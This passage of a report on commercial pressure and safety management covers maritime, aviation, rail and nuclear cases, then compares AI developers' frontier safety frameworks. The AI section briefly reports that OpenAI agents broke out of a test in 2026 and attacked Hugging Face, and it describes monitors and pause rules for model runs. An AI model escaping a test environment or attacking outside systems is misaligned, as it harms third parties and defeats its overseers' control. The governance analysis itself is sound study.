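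The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain. It determined that he had done too little to avoid the hurricane, had not used the most current weather information and had mustered the crew too late. During the night his officers had suggested changing course, and the NTSB found that he did not adequately consider their suggestions. It also found that the company's inadequate oversight and inadequate safety management system contributed to the sinking.

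TOTE had not identified heavy weather as a risk in its safety management system, and the Coast Guard had not used its powers to make the company identify specific risks, according to the list of contributing factors in the trade magazine Professional Mariner. TOTE also gave its ships no navigation support from shore. Heavy weather is an obvious danger to a cargo ship in the Caribbean in hurricane season, yet auditors had certified a system that omitted it.

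Investigators found no order to sail through the storm. The captain had overriding authority and could have taken a longer, more sheltered route. But there are signs that he did not feel entirely free. He emailed the company about using the sheltered route for the voyage home and waited for a reply, though he didn't need one. The company was also about to bring in new ships and had not chosen him to command one. He died with his crew, so we can only guess how much this affected his decisions.

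The officers who wanted to turn south could only advise the captain. His overriding authority protects a ship from a reckless manager ashore, but it doesn't help the crew when the captain himself is wrong. The designated person didn't help them either. The captain tried to reach him on the last morning to report that the ship was in trouble, but had to go through an answering service, and by then the ship was sinking. A company rule on how close its ships could come to a hurricane would have given the officers firmer grounds for objecting than their own judgement, and would have required somebody ashore to watch the forecast.

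### Boeing 737 MAX: company employees with the regulator's authority

Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, delegates tasks such as approving designs and witnessing tests to more than a thousand selected Boeing staff, according to *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the report of an independent expert panel. While doing these tasks, they represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, which must protect them from interference. They can refuse to approve a design, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

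The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing chose to modify the 737 because Airbus had announced a competing aircraft and a modification was faster and cheaper than a new design. Airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training if regulators certified the MAX as a variant of the existing 737. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, and somebody assessed each change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

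*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blames both Boeing and the FAA. It draws on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. A passage quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site, describes a Boeing employee with delegated authority who raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

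Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee replied that if a compliant model could have two fatal crashes in five months, the regulations were flawed. The condition most clearly missing was an outside check, because Boeing employees did much of the checking and FAA managers could overrule the agency's own specialists.

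#### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that the survey covered pressure from managers over safety-related approvals. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, 39 percent of those who answered felt that they were under undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The respondents worked on a range of airliners, so the percentages are not specific to the MAX. Congress got the results from an individual, not through Boeing's formal handover of documents.

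The percentages cover only the employees who answered, and those who felt pressured may have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to. They also measure what staff perceived, not what managers did. Even so, the 29 percent is worrying for any system that depends on reports, because an employee who is afraid to report pressure leaves no record for an auditor to find.

The FAA had similar concerns after the crashes, and in June 2019 and March 2020 it sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure on the employees who did the FAA's delegated work (Claims Journal, 2020). DeFazio and Larsen also describe a supervisor on the MAX assembly line who warned senior managers about "schedule pressure" in June 2018, four months before the first crash. Because his warning concerned the factory and the crashes followed from the design, it is evidence more about the company's priorities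 than about the cause of the crashes.

#### What the expert panel found in 2024

Boeing was still developing its company-wide safety management system when the two aircraft crashed, so the crashes don't show that a finished system failed. The panel's report is more useful here because it examined the system Boeing built afterwards, which the FAA had accepted for the commercial aircraft division in 2020. Congress ordered the review, and between March 2023 and February 2024 the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Because its methods were mainly qualitative, the panel could describe problems better than it could measure them.

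The panel found that Boeing's written procedures matched the international and American frameworks. But many employees did not know what the safety management system was for or what part they played in it, and staff in all roles doubted that it would last. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. It revised the main manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

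Several of the FAA panel's findings concern commercial pressure more directly:

- Boeing had detailed procedures for using the system to evaluate product safety decisions. It had none for working out which business decisions affected safety, or how to evaluate them.
- Employees distrusted the anonymity of the confidential reporting channel and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the reports into the system.
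- A manager who decided somebody's pay and promotion might also have to investigate a safety report from within his or her own reporting chain.
- Boeing had reorganized the staff who did delegated work to make them more independent, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decided who lost work first. Some of these employees said their assignments had changed after they raised concerns.
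- FAA employees described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled decisions by FAA staff and Boeing's delegated employees, without consulting them.

The first of these gaps is probably the most important. A decision to raise production, cut a test programme or move engineers to another site can affect safety without changing any drawing or part. A system that does not cover such decisions will miss most commercial instructions until they reach the people who must carry them out.

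From 2020, Boeing's board could also take back bonuses from executives who broke safety-related rules or negligently supervised somebody who did. But product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the annual bonus in 2022, according to the panel's calculation. The panel could not find objective evidence of the foundational commitment to safety that Boeing described. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

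### Pressure that nobody had to voice

The pressure on Thiokol was the most open of the five cases, since NASA's managers objected aloud to a specific recommendation. Even there, Mulloy could say he had only questioned the data. The memorandum that told staff to hurry the officers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was more direct than anything in the record of the Thiokol teleconference. On Piper Alpha, the *Deepwater Horizon* and the *El Faro*, staff knew what a delay would cost and didn't need a manager to tell them. Boeing probably had both kinds of pressure, though the survey percentages don't distinguish a manager's threat from an employee's own worry about a deadline.

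As on the *Herald*, a right to refuse was of limited use against this kind of pressure. The crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* had the power to refuse but didn't see the danger, and Boisjoly and Thompson, who did recognize the danger they faced, had no such power. A stronger clause protecting people who disobey orders would not have helped either group much, because neither had been given an order.

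A fixed limit that stops the work automatically would have done more in most of these cases, since nobody has to be brave or suspicious to obey it. But managers can waive limits, as Mulloy did. The commission criticized NASA for having no system that forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. Under such a system, a manager could still have issued a waiver, but he would have had to defend it to people who might not share his deadline, and six waivers in a row would have been hard to overlook.

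At least one programme seems to have managed this. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine's hull is sound and builds checks and balances into how that work is managed. *Reflections on safety* notes that the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, had not been certified, which the essay attributes to schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme. But investigators never settled why the *Scorpion* sank, so its loss is poor evidence that certification would have saved it.

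## Do safety management systems work, and do staff follow them under pressure?

To learn how often safety management systems succeed, researchers have to compare companies that have one with companies that don't, because accident inquiries can't show this. They have done so mostly for everyday workplace injuries, such as falls and crushed fingers, which the systems probably reduce. There is much less evidence on rare disasters, and hardly any of the comparison studies measured whether staff followed the procedures under deadline pressure.

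### Reviews of the research

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, searched eight databases for studies of systems meant to protect workers. They found 23 relevant articles, judged 13 good enough to use, and rated only one of those highly. The results were generally positive, although some studies found no effect on some measures. None found harm. Even so, Robson and colleagues decided they could not recommend for or against the systems.

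The British Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's appraisal of the review helps explain the reviewers' caution. Six of the 13 studies tracked workplaces over time, but only one of those had a comparison group. Some studies covered a single site, and in others so many employers refused to take part that the results may not apply elsewhere. The highly rated study was the only randomized trial, and it measured whether workplaces adopted the system but did not report whether injuries fell.

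All five studies of voluntary systems found benefits, but a company that volunteers probably cares more about safety to begin with. Six studies of compulsory systems, in Norway and Canada, are more useful for judging a legal requirement. They found fewer injuries that kept people off work and more worker involvement in safety, though some results for injury and illness showed no change. Robson and colleagues used only articles from peer-reviewed journals, so they could have missed disappointing results that nobody published. None of the dozen mediocre studies had negative findings, which makes that more likely. But the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), a summary of the review for employers, points out that a lack of good research does not mean the systems are ineffective.

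Five years later, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), in which Thomas looked for evidence that would apply to airlines, ships and railways. He started with 2,009 articles and kept 37, of which only 14 concerned systems designed to prevent rare disasters. Two of the 37 were about shipping and none was about railways. Eighteen relied entirely on surveys, often using one questionnaire to measure both the safety system and its results. A manager who feels good about the company will tend to rate both highly, so the two ratings will correlate even if the system does nothing.

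Some of the studies with harder data found significantly lower accident rates at manufacturing and chemical companies with certified systems. But only four studies compared objective safety data with the quality of safety management in industries where a disaster was possible, and their results were mixed. In a European study, scores on a standard safety audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous material. An American study found no real relationship between a company's everyday safety record and its catastrophic accidents.

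The American result is a serious problem for the rest of the evidence, because most of it is about everyday injuries. On the day of the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, visiting managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

Thomas writes in his summary that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but in his discussion he writes that even the most recent research cannot adequately answer the question. The studies he found better support the discussion. The effect is hard to measure partly because fatal accidents are rare. If a better system cuts an airline's fatal crashes from one every twenty years to one every forty, a five-year study will almost certainly miss the improvement.

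Thomas also notes that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes, and argues that logic alone justifies some safety measures. For example, a company that wants to avoid repeating an accident has to find out what caused it. This argument is convincing for accident investigation but less convincing for the power to refuse an order, because a worker can formally have that power and be too worried about her job to use it.

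Researchers have not filled the gap since. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which RAND Europe carried out, gathered 53 reviews published from 2015 onward. Twelve covered training, and only two covered organizational and management measures. The underlying studies were often poor, and many did not use objective measures of safety.

### What certification adds

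The best recent estimate is that certification to a safety management standard reduced the number of workplace injuries and illnesses by 20 percent. It comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a voluntary occupational safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. The study used certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than similar ones, so the study matched certified workplaces with comparable uncertified ones and compared how their injury figures changed.

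A one-fifth reduction is substantial, but matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new plant manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and fix the machines. The government's injury survey also relies on employers to report their own cases, and certification might change how carefully they do it.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets. Certification improved safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability, and the gains were larger at companies with complex operations in which one failure quickly leads to another. This is some reason to expect benefits in more hazardous industries. The findings also suggest that safety and profit conflict less over several years than in the short term, but the prospect of higher profits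 in three years does little to relieve the pressure on a manager who is about to miss a target.

### Lac-Mégantic and Canada's railways

Canada has required its federal railways to have safety management systems since 2001. In July 2013, an unattended train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the railway had written its safety management system in 2002 but did not begin to implement it until 2010, and the system was still not working effectively in 2013. The regional office of the regulator, Transport Canada, did not audit the system until 2010, even though its inspectors had repeatedly found the same problems at the company.

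The board's investigators identified four signs that the railway's safety management system was not working, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014). The railway had no internal safety audits, and its risk assessments were inconsistent. It also had weak processes for ensuring that staff were properly trained and for checking whether they followed the rules.

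Commercial pressure was clearest in the repair shop. Eight months before the accident, the lead locomotive's engine had failed. A standard repair would have been slow and expensive, and the company wanted the locomotive back in service, so the shop used an epoxy-like material that was too weak. On the night of the accident, the engine caught fire and firefighters shut it down. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure.

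The hand brakes alone should have held the train. The company's rules called for at least nine on a train of that length, and the driver had set seven. The rules also required him to test whether the hand brakes could hold the train by themselves, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train appeared secure. Investigators calculated that it needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes. An auditor could easily have checked whether a driver had set nine, but a train with nine set would still have been unsafe. When a rule specifies a number, staff need a way to test whether that number is enough, and somebody has to check that they do the test properly.

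Eight years after the accident, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* found that Transport Canada had made unsatisfactory progress in assessing whether railways' safety management systems worked. Several reports over the previous 14 years had recommended such assessments. The department also could not show that its own inspections and audits had made railways safer. At a parliamentary hearing, an MP asked whether this meant the department carried out tests without knowing if they were useful. Karen Hogan, the auditor general, said his summary was correct, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

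The full *Independent Auditor's Report* suggests one reason for the problem. In the 2019–20 financial year, Transport Canada completed 40,530 inspections of things such as track and equipment, but only 19 audits of safety management systems. It then ignored the audit results when deciding what to inspect. One of those audits found that a railway had written its whistleblowing policy without involving its employees, which might have been a useful warning that they might not report problems.

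None of this proves that the oversight failed. Canada had 17 percent more rail accidents in 2019 than its average over the previous ten years, but it also had more rail traffic. Other changes, such as new technology, affect safety as well, so even a diligent regulator would have trouble isolating its own effect. The Auditor General complained that the department had not measured its effect.

More recent evidence is no better. In its *Watchlist* for 2025, the Transportation Safety Board reports 37 rail investigations since 2010 with findings about safety management systems. The board says that railways have yet to demonstrate that their systems effectively reduce risk. It also compares accidents in Canadian aviation between 2010 and mid-2025. Airlines that must have a system had 90, and smaller operators that need not have one had 766. These totals are not adjusted for the amount of flying.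 The smaller operators also include air taxis, which often fly to places with fewer facilities, so this group would probably have more accidents with or without a system.

Mark Fleming, a specialist in safety culture, told Canadian MPs that two companies can have the same management system on paper and differ greatly in practice, according to openparliament.ca. He thinks a system needs a mature safety culture to work. If he is right, an auditor can't tell how well a railway's system works by reading only the manual.

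### Ships' records and what they leave out

Shipping losses can be compared before and after the ISM Code because it took effect on known dates, but the Code's effect is hard to isolate. By the insurer Allianz's count, the world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and now loses a few dozen. Navigation equipment, ship design and port inspections also improved over that period, and the Code soon covered almost every large ship, which left no good comparison group. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009) found that accidents caused by human error on Greek-flagged ships fell after the Code took effect. A group of experts who reported to the IMO in 2005 heard favourable opinions of the Code but lacked the data to establish how much it had reduced accidents.

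Accident trends are also only as reliable as the reports behind them. Psarros, Skjong and Eide (2010) compared two databases and estimated that each recorded fewer than half of the accidents to Norwegian ships that it should have. Minor incidents are probably reported even less often, since they are easier to hide than the loss of a ship. Bhattacharya (2012) studied two shipping companies and found that managers ashore thought the Code was working well, while seafarers on short contracts worried that reporting a mistake could keep them from getting their next job.

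The most direct evidence of staff hiding deviations comes from seafarers' rest records. International rules entitle seafarers to at least ten hours' rest in any 24-hour period and 77 hours in any week, and each ship must record the hours. Baumler and colleagues at the World Maritime University interviewed seafarers, inspectors and others in the industry for *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020). They found that crews routinely altered the records to show compliance. Ships often sailed with too few people to do the work within the limits, and when a captain reported a breach, the company tended to ask him to justify it instead of sending more crew.

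In a follow-up survey of more than 9,000 seafarers, which the university published in 2024, 88 percent said they exceeded the limits at least once a month and 64 percent admitted to adjusting their records. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all seafarers. But the sample is large, and people rarely say they have falsified records when they haven't.

The company puts the crew under commercial pressure without ordering anyone to break the rule. It decides how many people to employ and when the ship must arrive, and the crew adjusts the rest records to show compliance. The rule meets two of the five conditions because it is specific and outsiders check it, but they mostly check records written by the people under pressure. Inspectors would do better to compare the rest records with the times when the ship docked, loaded and sailed.

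The Transportation Safety Board's marine investigations support this. Over five years, it investigated nine accidents or incidents on vessels whose safety management systems met the requirements of the ISM Code but failed to identify, assess or reduce hazards. These cases show that compliance doesn't guarantee that a system will control hazards, but they can't show that the Code is ineffective, because the board does not say how many vessels with similar systems had no accident.

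### When workers use their right to stop

Companies often count how many times workers have stopped a job, but the count is hard to interpret. A low count might mean that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to stop it. Interviews are more informative. Weber and colleagues (2018) took the title of their study from a worker who said, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." They found that people deciding whether to stop work thought about how supervisors and workmates would react, and that contractors also thought about their next job.

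Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) add that workers seldom see a plain choice between stopping and continuing. They usually change how they do the job, for example by moving a vehicle or fetching another tool, and carry on. Most of the time this is sensible, since a workplace where people stopped for every difficulty would get little done. But it means that staff rarely use their authority to stop work while they believe they can manage, and those who are good at working around problems may be the last to use it.

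A fixed limit would help here, as it would have on the *Deepwater Horizon*. It also helps if stopping causes little disruption. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines often pull a cord to summon a team leader, and the line halts only if they can't fix the problem in time. An offshore crew or a ship's captain has no such small step between carrying on and causing a delay that the whole company will notice.

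### Submarines, reactors and airlines

Three American safety programmes have much better reputations. None has a comparison group, and people chose to study them because they appeared to succeed, so their records are weaker evidence than they seem. What they have in common is still worth examining.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since it set up its safety programme, SUBSAFE, it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, explains that the programme covers only the parts that keep water out and help a flooding submarine to surface. For those parts, contractors must provide measurements and test results, because the Navy does not accept assurances that the work is good. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't single-handedly approve a departure from the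 requirements. A separate technical authority decides which options are safe enough, and the manager chooses among those.

SUBSAFE still depends on honest records. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about three decades, until a colleague noticed in 2017. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. No submarine sank because of the steel, and the Navy could trace the castings and assess the danger. But SUBSAFE had accepted false test results for most of its existence, without any pressure on its managers to do so.

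American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. It keeps its ratings confidential, but chief executives know how their plants compare, and insurers take the results into account. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that this system works because one company's accident could shut down the whole industry, which gives competitors a selfish reason to be strict.

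Rees's best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized it for years without much effect. In 1987, the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer review had the most effect after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

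Commercial pressure has also affected safety decisions in the nuclear industry. In 2001, the regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection of possible cracks, but it agreed to the owner's request to keep the plant running until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

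Airlines have had a confidential reporting programme since 1976. The FAA tried running one itself, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing anything, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme has collected more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens, but they can be used to find hazards that have not yet caused an accident. American airlines became much safer between the late 1990s and 2010, before the FAA required them to have full safety management systems. Reporting may have contributed to this, along with better equipment and training.

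In all three programmes, someone outside the management chain responsible for the schedule sees the evidence. SUBSAFE and INPO can also impose consequences on a manager who disregards it. NASA's programme can't stop a flight, but it doesn't need to, because a captain can already refuse to take off.

Commercial pressure was probably weaker in two of the three. The Navy has deadlines and budgets but no commercial competitors. In the 1980s, most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies that could recover much of their costs from customers. Airlines compete fiercely, so they are the best evidence that good reporting can survive in a commercial business. But pilots have licences, strong unions and a personal interest in landing safely, a combination few other employees have. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance even in nuclear power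 and aviation, as well as in oil and gas, healthcare and rail.

### Does paperwork get in the way?

Some safety researchers think management systems can make work less safe. Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", such as forms, meetings and audits, from the safety of the work itself. Companies do a lot of safety work because it reassures managers, customers and regulators, whether or not it prevents accidents. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues in *The Bureaucratization of Safety* (2014) that the paperwork moves authority from people who understand a job to people who administer it.

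Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, found a good example in the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, which killed two workers and cut off most of Victoria's gas for two weeks. Esso had an elaborate safety management system that had recently done well in an audit. The official inquiry found that the system had become so complicated that it distracted attention from what was happening in the plant. Thomas's review suggests that this happens because companies keep adding good ideas to their systems, and no manager wants to be the one who removed a safety measure. Since the budget is limited, each addition leaves less time for the measures that matter. Researchers still can't say with confidence which measures matter.

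A company can't audit a procedure that nobody has written down, though the critics are right about bad paperwork. Without the rule about testing hand brakes, investigators at Lac-Mégantic could have said only that the driver had made a poor judgement. Without a limit on working hours, the exhausted seafarers would have no reason to falsify their records, but they would also have no breach to report. Unwritten rules also favour whoever has more power, since a manager can later give a different version of them.

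Hopkins wants more specific rules in hazardous industries. He argues that when companies leave staff to weigh up each risk, cost and time will influence their decisions. Companies could follow his advice and still cut many forms. The documents worth keeping are those that specify when to stop work, or that an outsider can compare with what happened. Records produced automatically by the work, like those from an aircraft's flight recorder, are better still because they don't depend on a tired or frightened employee to fill them in.

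## What do AI developers have that resembles a safety management system?

The largest AI developers have frontier safety frameworks, which cover much of what shipping and aviation rules call hazard identification and risk control. The frameworks do less to support staff under commercial pressure. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on a release, and neither company's published rules let the people who test a model hold it back.

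### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, contains the company's own rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

Under the older framework, a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have enough safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments judges whether the safeguards are enough. It can recommend a release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but its guidance "goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions",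 according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, and lets that person accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision.

The group is better placed than Thiokol's engineers were before the *Challenger* launch, because its advice reaches the top of the company without passing through a project manager. But it can't stop a release. If the chief executive wants to keep the release date, only the board can overrule him.

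Under the newer framework's firmer rule, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which gives an investigator something to compare with later events. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment", and the framework sets no minimum period of testing, so a manager who cut an evaluator's time from ten days to four would not break any explicit rule in it.

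The *Preparedness Framework* also makes an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Having to announce the change probably deters OpenAI somewhat. But staff are likely to be under the most pressure just after a rival's launch, when the company wants to catch up, and its own employees judge whether the conditions are met.

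Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected violation under an internal policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate. Its legal department oversees changes to the newer framework. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight", a weaker term than approval, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. It publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, so it could launch a model under a changed rule weeks before publishing the change.

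OpenAI adopted more concrete rules after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's more capable models during training and evaluation. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

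This is the closest thing to stop-work authority in the published rules of either company. It has a fixed time limit, and nobody has to prove that the danger is real. However, it covers an alarm during a run, so it wouldn't help an evaluator who thinks a launch is too early. OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens if a team is expected to pause but carries on.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that some are not. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and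 reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and is still working on the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer puts it into practice. The officer approves relevant development and release decisions, oversees the allocation of sufficient resources, receives reports of non-compliance, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The contract review is useful because the company may promise a customer a model by a certain date months before anyone tests it, and that promise can create commercial pressure to release it.

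Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. They need the approval of the board and the Trust only if their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers create anyway. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases, because the executives who feel the competition can't make the decision alone.

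Since both executives have to approve the report, the officer may be able to block a release by refusing. But the approval procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between them, and the officer may be close to the business. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The company has since sold shares to the public, which is another source of pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

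Outsiders have a limited role in these decisions. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could automate much of AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they may publish their criticisms. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them. It hopes to complete these reviews before the board sees a report, and says it may require this later. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees.

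Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review process the company follows before using a new model internally. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

#### Deviations and changes to the policy

Anthropic's rule on deviations is looser than shipping's. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow the description or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. The public should therefore learn about these changes, possibly six months later, but this rule does not require anyone to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also sets safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and acknowledges that this work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It says it will "strive to avoid" weakening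 a goal simply because the company can't meet it.

The policy changes often. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Other changes have made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, issued in April 2026, gave the Trust its powers over external review.

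One early change shows how hard it is for an outsider to judge a rewritten procedure. Anthropic's public record of past versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 disclosure that the company had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is plausible, and the three days probably made no difference to safety, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same reason. Anthropic did at least volunteer the breach, which an outsider would have had trouble discovering.

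For the most advanced models, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go further than its own commitments. The recommendations include controls strong enough to stop anyone in a company, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing its internal usage policy. Anthropic's own plan for such models relies more on monitoring, testing and published reports, and the company explains that it can't guarantee safety at that level on its own.

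### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, is stronger on technical procedure than on governance. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and tests for early signs that a model is approaching them. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before releasing it. For some models that could speed up AI research, it does the same before large-scale internal use. Corporate governance bodies approve the safety case. The previous version gave examples of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, but neither version assigns the decision to a particular executive or gives staff a channel for reporting departures from the framework. Google may well have both internally, but outsiders can't hold the company to unpublished rules.

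Meta's 2025 framework also leaves the decision to a leadership team that it does not identify. xAI's framework of August 2025 is more specific but sets a low standard. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI required it to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could check that number, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. A company can therefore meet the first of the five conditions, which requires a specific rule, without protecting anyone much.

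### Comparison with the shipping code

The ISM Code has no exact equivalent of aviation's accountable executive, so the first row of the table uses the Code's requirement that companies define responsibilities. The marks apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules and don't measure how well either company follows them.

| Element | ISM Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable manager | Clause 3.2: written responsibilities for everyone whose work affects safety | **Partial.** Chief executive or delegate decides (Preparedness Framework, Appendix B); the newer framework assigns compliance to two companies (section 6) | **Present.** Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide (section 3.4) |
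| Designated person | Clause 4: monitors safety, with direct access to top management | **Partial.** Safety Advisory Group advises leadership (Preparedness Framework) | **Partial.** Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports but also approves releases (section 4, item 1) |
| Overriding authority | Clause 5.2: captain may put safety first | **Partial.** Teams pause a run after an uncleared alarm (August 2026 post); nothing similar for releases | **Partial.** Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases (section 4, item 1); no such power for evaluators |
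| Resources | Clauses 3.3 and 6.2: support for the designated person and the ship | **Partial.** Leadership must fund the work, with no stated minimum (Preparedness Framework, Appendix B) | **Partial.** Officer oversees "sufficient resources" (section 4, item 1) |
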